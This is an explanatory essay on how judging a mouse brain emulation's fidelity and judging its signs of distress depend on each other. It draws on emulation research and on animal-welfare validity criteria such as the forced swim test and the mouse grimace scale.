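# Validating brain emulations and validating signs of distress in them: the circularity problem

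## How fidelity and distress come to be judged by each other

A whole-brain emulation ("emulation" for short) is a computer model that aims to reproduce a particular nervous system's internal causal workings, at some chosen level of detail, as well as its behavior. Nobody has built one of a mouse or a human. Researchers are working towards emulations of worms and flies, and some hope to go on to mammals, to understand the brain or to test treatments without living animals. A close enough emulation of a mouse might be able to suffer as a mouse does.

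Anyone running a brain emulation would want to know its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the nervous system it copies in wiring, neural activity or behavior. They would also want to know whether it is in distress, a felt negative state such as pain, fear or misery. To detect distress, researchers would look for distress indicators, which are observable signs in behavior, physiology or neural activity that they take as evidence of distress. These signs are trustworthy only if the emulation is faithful, but part of the evidence for its fidelity is that it shows them.

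### Building an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes brain emulation in stages, illustrated here with an imagined mouse. While the mouse is alive, researchers record the activity of as many of its neurons as they can, with electrodes or with fluorescent markers that brighten as cells fire. They may also switch chosen neurons on and off with light to learn which activity causes which. After the mouse dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometers thick and image every section, usually under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

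A connectome made by electron microscopy shows where synapses are, but little about their transmitters or receptors, which help determine how strong each connection is. These strengths are among the model's adjustable parameters, which the wiring alone does not fix. Modelers tune the parameters until the model reproduces the firing they recorded in the living animal. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that sensory signals drive the model and its motor signals move the body.

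Zanichelli and colleagues give two ways of evaluating the result. Researchers can compare the model's predictions with neural activity held back from the fitting, or run the model in its body and compare its behavior with the original's. Because the mapping destroys the brain, researchers can compare the copy only with records of that mouse or with other mice.

Matching the animal's outputs would not by itself make the model an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at the chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can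 imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A model can have the minimum properties they set out for a "minimal brain emulation" without being a faithful one, because they treat fidelity as a further quantity, to be measured against the living original.

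Progress toward brain emulation differs by animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues review it as of September 2025. The worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has around ten complete connectomes. Models that join its nervous system to a body and surroundings reproduce basic behaviors, but researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once. For the fruit fly, there are proofread connectomes of a female brain and of a male's whole central nervous system. Models of the entire fly brain have predicted neural responses in circuits for feeding and grooming, and a fly model with a simulated body followed in 2026. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons. The largest in humans is about the same volume, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Some simulations approach the size of a human brain,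 but they use simplified neurons and serve as feasibility tests. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, describes the leading models as strong on connectivity but limited in behavioral validation, where validation means showing that a model represents what it aims to represent. An emulated mouse is therefore still a thought experiment, though some of the methods for judging one are already in use.

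### The pinched tail

According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg (2014) wrote in *Ethics of brain emulations* that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching an emulated mouse's tail. His concern was the person doing the pinching, but the example also raises the question of what a bystander learns when the simulated tail pulls away or stays still.

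With a living mouse the bystander learns something, because researchers have calibrated the sign. They have fixed what a withdrawal means by checking it in cases where they were already confident of the answer. That calibration covers a particular link, which runs from the felt state through the brain, spinal cord and nerves to the muscles of the tail. In an emulation somebody has built every part of that link, including the output channel, the path from the model's internal state to anything an observer can see. Hence the circle:

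1. Researchers can trust a distress indicator in a system only if the link from state to sign in that system matches the link in the brains on which they calibrated the indicator.
2. Researchers judge whether the link matches partly by whether the system shows the right signs.

The tail's withdrawal is evidence of pain if the emulation is faithful in this respect, but it is also some of the evidence that the emulation is faithful. Watching for it is little help to someone who doubts both the fidelity and the pain, because whether or not the tail withdraws, the result fits several accounts of what is going on inside the emulation.

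| Reading | The tail pulls away | The tail stays still |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and distressed | The pinch hurts, and the hurt shows as it would in the mouse | The emulation freezes, as a frightened mouse may |
| Faithful and not distressed | A reflex moves the tail, or the copy works and nothing in it feels | The living mouse would have ignored so light a pinch too |
| Distressed, with the sign lost | Does not arise | The path to the simulated muscles is broken |
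| Sign produced without distress | The withdrawal circuit works, and the circuits for unpleasant feeling are missing or wrong | Does not arise |

The second row covers two possibilities. A living animal can detect and avoid a harmful stimulus without feeling pain (the detecting and processing is called nociception), so a perfectly faithful mouse emulation might flick its tail without feeling pain either. The other possibility is that software does not feel at all, however well it copies the causes of behavior. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's worry that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons, particularly how they pass information between electrical and chemical form. A pinch test could not settle that question, and the circularity would remain even if we knew that software could feel. The last two rows show the practical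 dangers, which are a false negative (distress without the sign) and a false positive (the sign without distress).

When an emulated mouse pulls its tail away from a pinch, the movement cannot show whether the emulation is faithful and distressed or withdraws without distress. Suppose the pinch would hurt a living mouse, and an observer considers only four hypotheses, with probabilities invented for this example: the emulation is faithful and distressed, and withdraws (40 percent); it withdraws without distress (20 percent); it is distressed but cannot withdraw (20 percent); or it neither feels nor moves (20 percent). If the tail pulls away, the last two hypotheses are eliminated and the first two rise to 67 and 33 percent. The odds between them are still two to one, because by Bayes' rule an observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities,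 and both of these predict a withdrawal. A second observer, who started with the first two probabilities swapped, sees the same movement and ends at 33 percent for distress. If the tail stays still, both observers end with an even split between hidden distress and none.

Repeating the pinch a thousand times would not help either of them. A squeal would help only if the rival hypotheses made different predictions about it, and a modeler who had captured the movements of a mouse in pain would probably have captured its noises too.

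### Whether the circle is vicious

When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, and it already arises in ordinary emulation work. If the emulated mouse sits still where a real one would have jumped, Zanichelli and colleagues would look for missing structural detail, too few functional recordings to constrain the model, or a poor modeling choice. When the prediction is about distress, the indicator of distress could also be wrong.

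Researchers handle ordinary cases by checking each possible cause separately. They could check whether the model's motor neurons sent a command to move the tail. They could also see whether the tail moves when the mouse is walking, or go back to the images of the spinal cord and look for a tracing error. The reliability of these checks doesn't depend on the pinch test.

A circle is vicious when no such outside check exists, so that the match is the only reason to trust the sign and the sign is the only evidence for the match. The emulation case is not vicious by definition, because the second premise includes the word "partly". Wiring, neural activity held back from the fitting, and behavior unrelated to distress can all be used to judge fidelity without a distress indicator. If the emulated mouse predicted the firing of neurons that its builders had never fitted, found its food and learned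 a maze, most people would reasonably put more trust in its tail as a sign of distress.

The main question is how much an emulation's success in a maze shows about the rest of the emulation. Distress depends on affective circuits, the neural systems that produce pleasant and unpleasant states, and on the link from those circuits to the muscles. If success in the maze is good evidence that these are also emulated accurately, validating signs of distress is a hard but normal problem of testing. If it is poor evidence, the only remaining test for the states that matter most is the sign of distress itself, which can't be trusted unless the emulation is already known to be accurate.

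Leaving signs of distress out of the accuracy tests would remove the second premise but not the first. The match that the first premise demands would then depend on the results of the other tests. This omission could easily happen without anyone deciding on it. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, ties an emulation's success to criteria that depend on its purpose, and concentrates on those relevant to cognitive function. A model could meet such criteria before anyone had tested its response to a tail pinch.

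Living animals pose a version of the same problem, since nobody can inspect a mouse's feelings either. But a mouse shares ancestry and much of its physiology with humans, who can say when something hurts, and observers can assume that its tail is connected to its spinal cord in the normal way. In an emulated mouse, that connection is one of the things in doubt.

### What is already in print

*Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's notice of Sandberg's paper, lists among his concerns how anyone would know that emulations are accurate enough to be worthwhile scientific tools and, separately, whether they can suffer. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg uses fidelity to judge distress. Asked what would count as evidence that a software animal lacks consciousness, he answers that a simple case would be internal electrical activity unlike the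 real animal's, because that would suggest the simulation is not close at all. A failure of fidelity would therefore weaken the case for distress. Without such evidence, his rule is to treat the emulation as one would the animal. He also told Live Science that there would be no easy way to prove that software suffers.

Others have approached the first premise through monitoring. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that owns an emulation called Emma and tries to keep her out of the states known to correspond to pain in humans. But training would put Emma into states well outside the normal human range, where human neuroscience may not be a reliable guide. The paper also notes that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, so if a sign of distress disappears, the company may have removed it deliberately. Chomanski describes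 a consequence that worries several philosophers, which is that builders who cannot tell what a created being experiences will not know that it is suffering and so cannot stop it.

The second premise is standard practice in neuroscience, where it has nothing to do with welfare. Zanichelli and colleagues use comparison with the original's behavior as one of their two evaluations, and their preface says they do not examine ethics or consciousness. No published work seems to combine the two premises and describe the full circularity, although the literature is scattered across several fields and such a paper may exist.

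There are four possible responses to this circularity. The first is to establish an emulation's fidelity through other evidence before reading distress indicators in it. The second is to apply distress tests proven on living animals to emulations, on the grounds that a test that has worked across many kinds of brain does not need a perfect copy. The third is to calibrate fidelity and distress against each other in rounds, starting from standards known to be imperfect and correcting both along the way. The fourth is to protect emulated animals without waiting for validation, on the view that the people who run them owe them care while the question remains open.

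## The view that an accurate copy must come first

On this view, a researcher leaves the tail pinch until last. She first uses tests unrelated to pain to show that the emulated mouse reproduces the causal workings of the living mouse's brain. Then she uses what researchers already know about mice to work out what the living mouse would feel in the same situation. If it would be in pain and the emulation is accurate, she concludes that the emulation is in pain too, whether or not its simulated tail moves. She can also trust the tail's movement as a sign of pain, because she has already checked the path from the brain to the tail.

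Testing fidelity first would help the two observers who could not settle their disagreement by pinching. They ended with odds on distress of two to one and one to two. In that example, the pinch would hurt a living mouse. If we set aside the possibility that software cannot feel, an emulation that withdraws without distress must therefore be unfaithful somewhere. Suppose a faithful emulation passes a fidelity test nine times in ten, and an unfaithful one three times in ten. One pass would triple both observers' odds, to six to one and three to two. After a pass on a second, independent test with the same pass rates, both would put the probability of distress above 80 percent.

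The Carboncopies Foundation's 2026 statement *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* uses the example of a program that emulates the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, by recreating its instruction set and timing. Programmers who had checked the instructions and timing would expect the emulator to run a game they had never tried on it. On this view, researchers who had checked that an emulation accurately copied a mouse's brain would likewise expect it to reproduce the mouse's distress, even if they had never tested it for distress.

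The inference also needs the premise that a system with the same causal workings has the same experiences. The Carboncopies Foundation accepts this premise. Its newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) summarizes a model by the neuroscientist Randal Koene, in which a first-person perspective necessarily arises in any system that has a consciously accessible model of the world, a learned model of itself within it, and relations that tie everything else to that self. The foundation concludes that an accurate reconstruction of a brain's structure and function would, in principle, reproduce the person's subjective sense of being. But it also says that the model does not explain the particular character of individual experiences, which would include the painfulness of pain. A defender of the view could drop Koene's model and keep the premise, which many philosophers hold on other grounds.

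### Two standards of accuracy

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between a real person's characteristics and those of the emulation made from their brain. They would measure it with a large battery of tests. Some measure properties of the network, such as how often neurons fire, how closely they fire together and how they respond to a stimulus. Most of the others are standard psychological tests, including mazes, card sorting, retelling a story and naming the ink color of a printed color word. The emulation's results should match the person's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have the same trouble reading. The battery includes questionnaires about mystical experiences but no test of pain, fear or mood. They describe even a comprehensive battery as necessary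 but not sufficient.

Both of them work at Carboncopies, but the foundation's 2026 statement has a different emphasis. The foundation was responding to Eon Systems, a company that had presented a simulated fly as an "upload", and it objected, among other things, that a preprogrammed body can make almost any brain signal look like behavior. It argues that an ordinary AI agent succeeds if it gets through a maze efficiently, whatever its internal logic, but that an emulation succeeds to the extent that its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as the living fly's, including when the fly is not performing a task. The foundation would check, for example, whether the emulated fly's internal compass has the same dynamics as a real one. It acknowledges that the field has not agreed on a full list of criteria.

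These standards give different verdicts on a model that passes behavioral tests with the wrong internal activity, as some fly models do. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, used the real wiring to simulate the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns which odors go with reward or punishment. Liu taught the model sixty odors in sequence and scored how many it retained, varying seven unmeasured quantities that the wiring does not determine, including the share of active cells that belong to one subtype. Tuning the model until it learned well favored a low share. Imaging of living flies implies a share of about 44 percent, at which the model failed to learn. Selecting a model by its learning score alone would therefore have meant accepting one with the wrong mix of active cells. Liu also describes an ensemble of fly vision models in which two groups had almost identical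 average errors on their task (5.297 and 5.316), although one type of motion-sensitive neuron preferred opposite directions in the two groups.

Behavior can also fail to match even when the brain model is accurate. Linssen and Koene expect people's personality, needs and goals to change once they leave their biological bodies, so they suggest running the tests immediately after the upload. An emulated mouse in a crude simulated body might refuse to explore a maze for similar reasons.

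Inferring distress requires the stricter standard because the inference goes from shared causes to shared feelings, and many different internal settings can produce the same behavior. But researchers can check an emulation's internal activity only where they have recorded the original's. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain individually will remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. For a mouse, the stricter standard would therefore mean checking a sample and extrapolating to the rest.

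### The Brain Emulation Challenge

Both standards compare a model with an original that nobody fully understands. In the Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, the organizers say that there is no standard reference brain with fully understood circuits for any species, with the worm barely an exception. Their solution is to invent brains. They take the idea from ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that allowed computer-vision researchers to compare methods on the same task. Each round of the Challenge has four steps:

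1. The organizers' software, BrainGenix, grows a network of virtual neurons, then selects and tunes the synapses so that the network performs some function, which the organizers keep secret.
2. The software simulates the data that laboratory instruments would collect from this tissue, including electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging (the fluorescent marker method), with realistic noise and artifacts.
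3. Participants receive only these data and use them to build a working model.
4. The organizers compare the model with the original, mainly on whether it performs the hidden function, and also on its activity and its wiring.

Some practice circuits are public. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* describes one with seven neurons, which spikes when exactly one of its two inputs spikes, and another that stores seven patterns of activity, each representing a position in a maze. The scoring report is meant to list the edits that would turn the participant's wiring into the true wiring.

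The Challenge is at an early stage. The Carboncopies Foundation's *BrainGenix-EVM* describes the scoring measures as goals that may not yet be fully implemented. According to the Foundation's *Challenge Level 1*, the organizers had not released the first data set as of October 2026. It will contain very few neurons, of only two types, and no other kinds of cell.

If the Challenge works as planned, it will help to break the second half of the circle, in which researchers judge fidelity partly by signs of distress. A participant who recovers the hidden circuit has shown that a reconstruction method works without relying on those signs. If the method also succeeded on harder circuits, its results on a real mouse would deserve more trust, but not complete trust. The organizers say that success on synthetic tissue does not guarantee success on biological tissue, and that some of their assumptions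 about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete.

The Challenge cannot calibrate distress indicators, the other half of the circularity problem. Calibration requires cases where distress is known to be present or absent, and the organizers know only what they put into a synthetic brain. They could build a circuit that makes a simulated tail withdraw from a pinch and verify that it withdraws. To know whether the pinch hurt, they would need either an established theory of which circuits feel or an indicator they already trusted in synthetic brains. The planned circuits perform functions such as logic, memory, navigation and feature detection, and none involves emotion.

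People who hold this view could still learn from a synthetic brain how often models that perform the hidden function have the wrong internal workings. The organizers could measure this because they plan to score function, activity and wiring on the same circuit. If it turned out to be rare, behavioral tests would be better evidence of fidelity than the fly models suggest.

### Tests that leave distress out

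With a real animal, the simplest test is to fit the model's parameters to part of a recording, say the first forty minutes of an hour, and see how well the model predicts the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorized its data. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings, made without interfering with the brain, are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters.

García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, show why with a toy system that has a single variable, *x*. Apart from random noise, *x* changes at the rate

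−(*ax*³ − *cx* − *d*) + *bu*

The part in parentheses gives the system two stable states, like a ball that can rest in either of two valleys. The input *u* pushes the ball, and *b* sets how strongly. Without an input, *u* is zero and *b* has no effect, so systems with *b* = 1 and *b* = 10 can produce identical records. A pinch is also an input, so a model fitted only to recordings of an undisturbed mouse could match all of them and still react to a pinch ten times too strongly.

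The remedy is to silence or stimulate chosen neurons in the living animal, make the same change in the model and compare the responses. Researchers have to leave some of these perturbations out of the fitting so that the model's responses to them are real predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to use this method to map how strongly neurons influence one another, starting with animals as small as the worm. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a fly vision model, similarly concludes that a connectome does not single out one mechanism but makes rival mechanisms concrete enough to test by intervening.

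García Alanis and colleagues tested how much perturbation helps. They trained two identical neural networks on 60 of their toy systems, one on undisturbed runs and the other on runs with inputs, then adapted each network to 20 new systems. With two to five measurements per new system, the network trained with inputs better predicted how those systems would respond to perturbation. This advantage matters less when data are plentiful, because a simple equation of the correct form, fitted from scratch, became competitive as the number of measurements grew. The task was also easier than it would be in any laboratory, because the networks received the exact rate of change with no measurement noise.

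None of these tests relies on a sign of distress, but each is informative only about conditions like those in which the researchers ran it. García Alanis and colleagues give the example of a model fitted around one valley, which reproduces the undisturbed record perfectly but lacks the other valley. If calm is one valley and panic the other, an emulation could pass every test based on a calm mouse and still be unable to panic, or panic without cause. It would pass those tests as often as a faithful emulation does, so passing them would not change the two observers' odds. The strength of the view therefore depends on whether the tests cover the parts of the brain and the states in which distress arises.

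### How much accuracy is enough

No emulation will match its original perfectly, so someone has to decide which mismatches matter. Linssen and Koene recall that Sandberg and Bostrom considered eleven levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap, from a single equation for a whole population of neurons down to individual molecules. Even at one level, modelers must make many choices, such as how many segments to divide a neuron into, and Linssen and Koene find no well-established rules for them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that it is unresolved which details are necessary, and that experiment must settle the question. They also note that models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that alters how whole circuits respond.

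Whether an experiment shows that a detail is necessary depends on what the researchers chose to measure. According to *ApproxBrain* (2026), the usual way to find a minimal circuit in a connectome model is to remove neurons for as long as one chosen output stays above a threshold. If the output is feeding, the procedure will remove anything that feeding does not need, and the result may be an excellent model of feeding with nothing left that could suffer. Choosing an output that tracks suffering would avoid this, but that would require the distress indicator that this view was meant to do without.

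Defenders can reasonably reply that modelers should keep adding detail until it stops making a difference. Linssen and Koene describe a case where this works. If a simulation advances in time steps that are too long, its neurons fire in artificial synchrony. The synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, and a modeler can observe this without any theory of feeling. If feeling depends only on neural activity, a further detail that doesn't change any neuron's activity in any state cannot matter for feeling. But the method only works for details that someone has measured and can include in the simulation. A modeler with no data on neuromodulators cannot find out whether adding them would change anything.

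Defenders could also turn to living animals to learn what matters for feeling. Researchers can block a chemical signal in a mouse and see whether the signs of pain subside, using indicators calibrated in mice. These experiments need no emulation, so they aren't circular. Modelers would learn what they must not leave out, but not how crudely they could represent it.

At present, whoever pays for an emulation would decide how accurate it must be. Linssen and Koene expect people and companies to trade accuracy against cost in different ways, with cheaper emulations for those who cannot afford better ones. They propose laws on minimum acceptable fidelity and a standard set of tests. If regulators took the tests from Linssen and Koene's list, they would certify emulations without examining pain.

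Linssen and Koene also warn that emulations built with fewer resources could be prone to mental disorders, including new ones not found in nature. This is a serious problem for inferring the copy's distress from the original's, because that inference can't detect distress the original would never have had. An emulation whose fear circuits were poorly inhibited might be terrified in a quiet cage where any living mouse would be asleep. A laboratory would probably run many inaccurate mouse emulations before it produced an accurate one, and a modeler who relied on fidelity alone could say only that they had failed the tests.

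## The view that distress tests proven on animals can be carried over

On this view, a laboratory that wants to know whether any of the dozens of inaccurate mouse emulations it has run suffered should examine them much as a veterinarian examines a sick rat. She looks for a hunched posture, grinding teeth, weight loss and narrowed eyes, which earlier work tied to pain in other animals. She does not compare the rat's brain with a reference brain. A defender can argue that if such methods work on fish, dogs, sheep and monkeys, whose brains differ a great deal, they should also work despite the differences between a mouse and an imperfect copy of one.

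Such methods could also detect distress that the original would never have had. If an emulated mouse cowered in a quiet cage, a veterinarian would say that it looked afraid, even if a living mouse would not have cowered there.

Signs of distress do not always transfer, even among animals. Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, points out that they can vary with species, strain, age and disease. Researchers therefore have to validate a sign again in each new kind of animal, and they have standards for doing so. In the most plausible version of the view, researchers would treat an emulated mouse as a new strain and put the signs through the same tests.

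### Three kinds of validity

In *The validity of animal models of depression*, Willner (1984) reviewed eighteen laboratory procedures meant to model human depression and judged them by three kinds of validity that researchers still use.

Face validity means that the animal's condition looks like the human one. Willner wanted the animal to show several features that are specific to depression and occur together in some group of patients. He also wanted antidepressants to work in the animal as they do in people, with an effect that appears or grows over repeated doses.

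An animal model has predictive validity if treatments that work in people also work in the model and useless ones do not. The model should respond to antidepressants of different chemical types, and drugs that are potent in patients should be potent in the animal. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (2022) describes missing an effective drug as a false negative and picking out an ineffective one as a false positive.

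Construct validity means that the test tracks the state itself. Willner asked whether researchers could interpret both the animal's behavior and the human symptom unambiguously, whether the two were homologous (the same trait in both species), and whether evidence and theory tied that symptom to depression. Only six of the eighteen procedures might have all three kinds of validity.

Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, divided these categories more finely. They ask separately whether the species and strain are suitable, whether the illness arises in a similar way, whether the same mechanism produces it, whether the outward signs match, and whether causes and treatments have similar effects. They insist on judging mechanism and outward signs independently because a sign results from one mechanism interacting with many others, so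 two animals with the same fault in their serotonin system could behave differently. With an emulation, the greater worry is that a modeler could match the behavior without reproducing the mechanism.

### Mason's five tests

Willner was judging whether a rat could stand in for a depressed patient. Mason, an animal welfare scientist at the University of Guelph, asks whether a sign shows what the animal itself is feeling, which is closer to what an emulation's keeper needs to know. She describes five tests of whether a sign indicates negative feeling.

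| Test | What researchers do | What they assume | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as models | Find signs that accompany the feeling in people who report it, and look for them in animals | The species shares the relevant biology with humans | Drooling and groaning as signs of nausea in dogs |
| Aversive situations | Put animals in conditions they avoid when they have a choice | Avoidance reflects a bad feeling | Stillness and keeping to the edges of the tank in zebrafish |
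| Threats to fitness | Expose animals to conditions that would have endangered their ancestors' survival or breeding | Animals evolved to feel bad about such threats and still do | Repetitive mouthing of the cage bars in mice that lost their mothers early |
| Drugs | Give drugs that change feelings and see whether the sign changes | The drugs affect feelings as researchers think they do | Anti-anxiety drugs reduce the time rodents spend in the walled arms of a raised maze |
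| Other indicators | Check whether a new sign varies with signs already validated in the species | The older signs are valid | Pain scales for faces, checked against tooth-grinding, lameness and hunching |

Mason argues that a sign deserves more confidence the more tests it passes, because each test rests on a different assumption. She also wants signs to be sensitive to small changes in feeling and selective for the feeling in question, but says no sign is perfect. Weight loss can reveal suffering in a sick animal, but it comes too late in a fast illness, and fluid in the abdomen can mask it. She says that feelings remain private even after careful validation, so researchers can only infer them.

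### What a floating rat feels

Researchers have long used the forced swim test while disagreeing about what it measures. In 1977, Roger Porsolt and colleagues put rats in a cylinder of water for fifteen minutes, and again for five minutes the next day. The rats first swam and tried to climb out, then mostly floated, moving only enough to keep their heads above water. Rats given antidepressants between the two sessions floated less. Porsolt's team took the floating as a sign of despair, in which the rat had learned that it could not escape and had given up. Pryce (2026), in *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States*, objects that the original report conflated a drug-screening method with a guess about what rats feel, and that researchers came to treat the guess as fact by repeating it.

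The test did well on one part of predictive validity. Willner calculated a correlation of 0.58 between antidepressants' potency in the test and their potency in patients, and found no significant correlation for any of the other procedures. But stimulants, antihistamines and opiates also reduced floating, and in rats the test missed three drugs he counted as effective. He concluded that the test had a small degree of face validity and had not yet been shown to have construct validity.

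Many researchers now think that a floating rat is saving energy. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats stayed in the water for up to two hours. The rats that floated stayed up, and those that had struggled more in the first fifteen minutes were more likely to sink later. In another experiment, rats floated more if they already knew the cylinder, even if it had been empty when they first saw it, so they could not have been despairing over an earlier failed escape.

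Molendijk and de Kloet (2021), in *Forced swim stressor*, report further evidence that floating is partly learned. By the end of the first session, rats without adrenal glands floated about 70 percent of the time, as much as other rats. The next day, normal rats again floated about 70 percent of the time, but the rats without adrenal glands floated only 28 percent of the time. Injecting them with the missing type of stress hormone just after the first session restored the floating. The hormone seems to help rats remember what they did. Despair on the second day would also depend on memory, so this result alone does not rule it out. But a drug that reduces floating might be impairing memory instead of improving mood.

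Molendijk and de Kloet also checked how often the swim test agreed with other tests in the same studies. It agreed with the tail suspension test, in which a mouse hangs by its tail (odds ratio about 10.7, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 57). It showed no association with a loss of interest in sugar water, a common sign of reduced pleasure (odds ratio 0.75), or with tests of anxiety (0.89). Both the swim and tail suspension tests trap an animal and time how long it struggles, so their agreement could come from a shared error, which is a weakness of validating one sign by another.

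The forced swim test still has defenders. *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* (2023) cites several reviews in which licensed antidepressants changed how long rodents floated, though it warns that studies finding no effect may have gone unpublished. According to the University of Bristol's *Forced swim test case study*, a British advisory committee found the test justified for studying the neurobiology of stress. However, Viktorov, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed experiments with the class of drugs that includes ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, and found signs that the swim and tail suspension tests have poor predictive validity for these drugs. Of the 212 papers from 2018 to 2020 that Molendijk and de Kloet sampled, 58 percent still described floating as depression-like. Australia's national medical research council has since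 ruled out new projects that use the swim test as a model of human depression, as Medianet (2023) reported.

Floating would be even harder to interpret in an emulated mouse. If living rodents float because swimming tires them and tired animals sink, the emulation's floating would depend on whether its simulated body tires and sinks. A modeler could make it float more by adjusting the body's buoyancy, without changing the brain.

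### Painkillers that failed in people

Pain-sensing nerve fibers release a molecule called substance P in the spinal cord, where it acts on the NK1 receptor. In the 1990s, several drug companies developed chemicals that blocked this receptor. The blockers reduced signs of pain in animals with inflamed tissue or injured nerves, and the companies took them into human trials.

The results were mostly disappointing. In one trial, about two hundred people with painful osteoarthritis took the blocker lanepitant, the common painkiller naproxen or a placebo. Lanepitant did not relieve pain better than the placebo, but naproxen did, so the trial could detect relief. Blockers also failed against migraine and diabetic nerve pain, although one small trial after dental surgery had found some relief. The pharmacologist Raymond Hill reviewed the failures in 2000 in *NK1 (substance P) receptor antagonists: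 why are they not analgesic in humans?* Poor access to the brain does not seem to fully explain the failures, because doctors now prescribe another blocker, aprepitant, to prevent nausea and vomiting from chemotherapy.

Perhaps the animal tests measured nociception, and the blockers dampened reflexes without reducing pain. Mason suggests that indicators of doubtful validity may help explain why animal research has produced so few new pain treatments. Or perhaps the blockers did relieve the animals' pain, and substance P matters more to pain in those species than in humans. The trials don't show which explanation is right, because patients' reports cover only what happened in patients. Someone who used a pain sign from mice on an emulation would face the same ambiguity. If the sign behaved differently in the emulation, either it had never tracked pain or the emulation differed from the mouse.

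### The mouse grimace scale

The grimace scale has a better record. Langford, Mogil and colleagues introduced it in *Coding of facial expressions of pain in the laboratory mouse* (2010), following the practice of judging infants' pain from their faces. They filmed mice before and after injecting dilute acetic acid into the abdomen, which makes mice writhe. Observers who did not know which pictures were taken after the injection scored five features from 0 to 2: narrowed eyes, bulging nose, bulging cheeks, ear position and whisker position. They distinguished mice in pain from mice not in pain 72 percent of the time, and 97 percent with high-definition video.

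Grimace scores fell when the mice received morphine, as they should if the face reflects pain. Pain lasting minutes or hours produced a grimace, but very brief pain and the long-lasting pain of nerve injury did not, so a calm face does not show that a mouse is free of pain. The team also damaged the front part of the insula, a cortical region that seems to contribute to the unpleasantness of pain in humans. Afterwards the mice grimaced less but writhed as much as before. This suggests that grimacing depends on affective circuits that writhing does not need, and so is a better sign of felt pain than writhing, which the spinal cord could largely produce alone.

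Of the three cases, the grimace has the strongest claim to construct validity in living mice. If an emulated mouse had a face, observers could already score it, but whether the score was evidence of distress would depend on what caused the face to move.

### What each kind of validity is worth in an emulation

Giving an emulation face validity takes little effort. A modeler could film living mice and adjust the connections to the simulated facial muscles until they moved the same way. The emulation would then grimace at a pinch whether or not it felt pain. Like the tail withdrawal, the grimace would not change the two observers' odds.

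A grimace from an emulated mouse would count for more if nobody had used recordings of mice in pain to build the model. Suppose the modelers had measured how the nerves control the facial muscles, connected the emulated brain accordingly, and tested it only on sniffing and chewing. If a pinch then produced a grimace with all five features, it would confirm a prediction that could have failed. That would be good evidence that the pathway from the harmful stimulus to the face was accurate. It would be weaker evidence of feeling, because a model could get that pathway right and the insula wrong.

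The observers can learn more from predictive validity if simulated painkillers work as real ones do. Morphine relieves pain by acting on opioid receptors, which make neurons less active and reduce the transmitter they release. A modeler could mimic this by reducing the activity of every simulated neuron that has the receptor. But an emulation built mainly from a connectome might have no opioid receptors for simulated morphine to act on. If the emulated mouse kept grimacing, the observers would learn only that the receptors were missing.

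Adding the receptors creates the opposite risk. If the modeler adjusts the receptors' strength until the grimace fades, as it does in living mice, it will fade in every version of the model, distressed or not. To learn anything, she would have to place the receptors using independent maps of where mice have them, take their effects from experiments on single neurons, and keep all data on drugged mice out of the fitting.

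Suppose she does this, and suppose that simulated morphine would reduce the grimace in eight out of ten emulations that were in pain, and in four out of ten that had working reflexes but no pain. Morphine dampens reflexes too, so the grimace would sometimes fade even without pain. The first observer started with odds of two to one in favor of distress, and the second with odds of one to two. If the grimace fades, their odds double to four to one and one to one. This is progress, but the second observer is still undecided.

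Testing several drugs seems an obvious improvement, since Willner wanted potency in a model to match potency in patients. But ranking five opioids correctly would be less impressive than the 120 possible orders suggest, because an opioid's potency depends heavily on how tightly it binds to the receptor, and the modeler would have supplied those figures herself. Drugs that act on different receptors in different places would be a harder test, because their effects depend on circuits that she had not adjusted to produce the answer.

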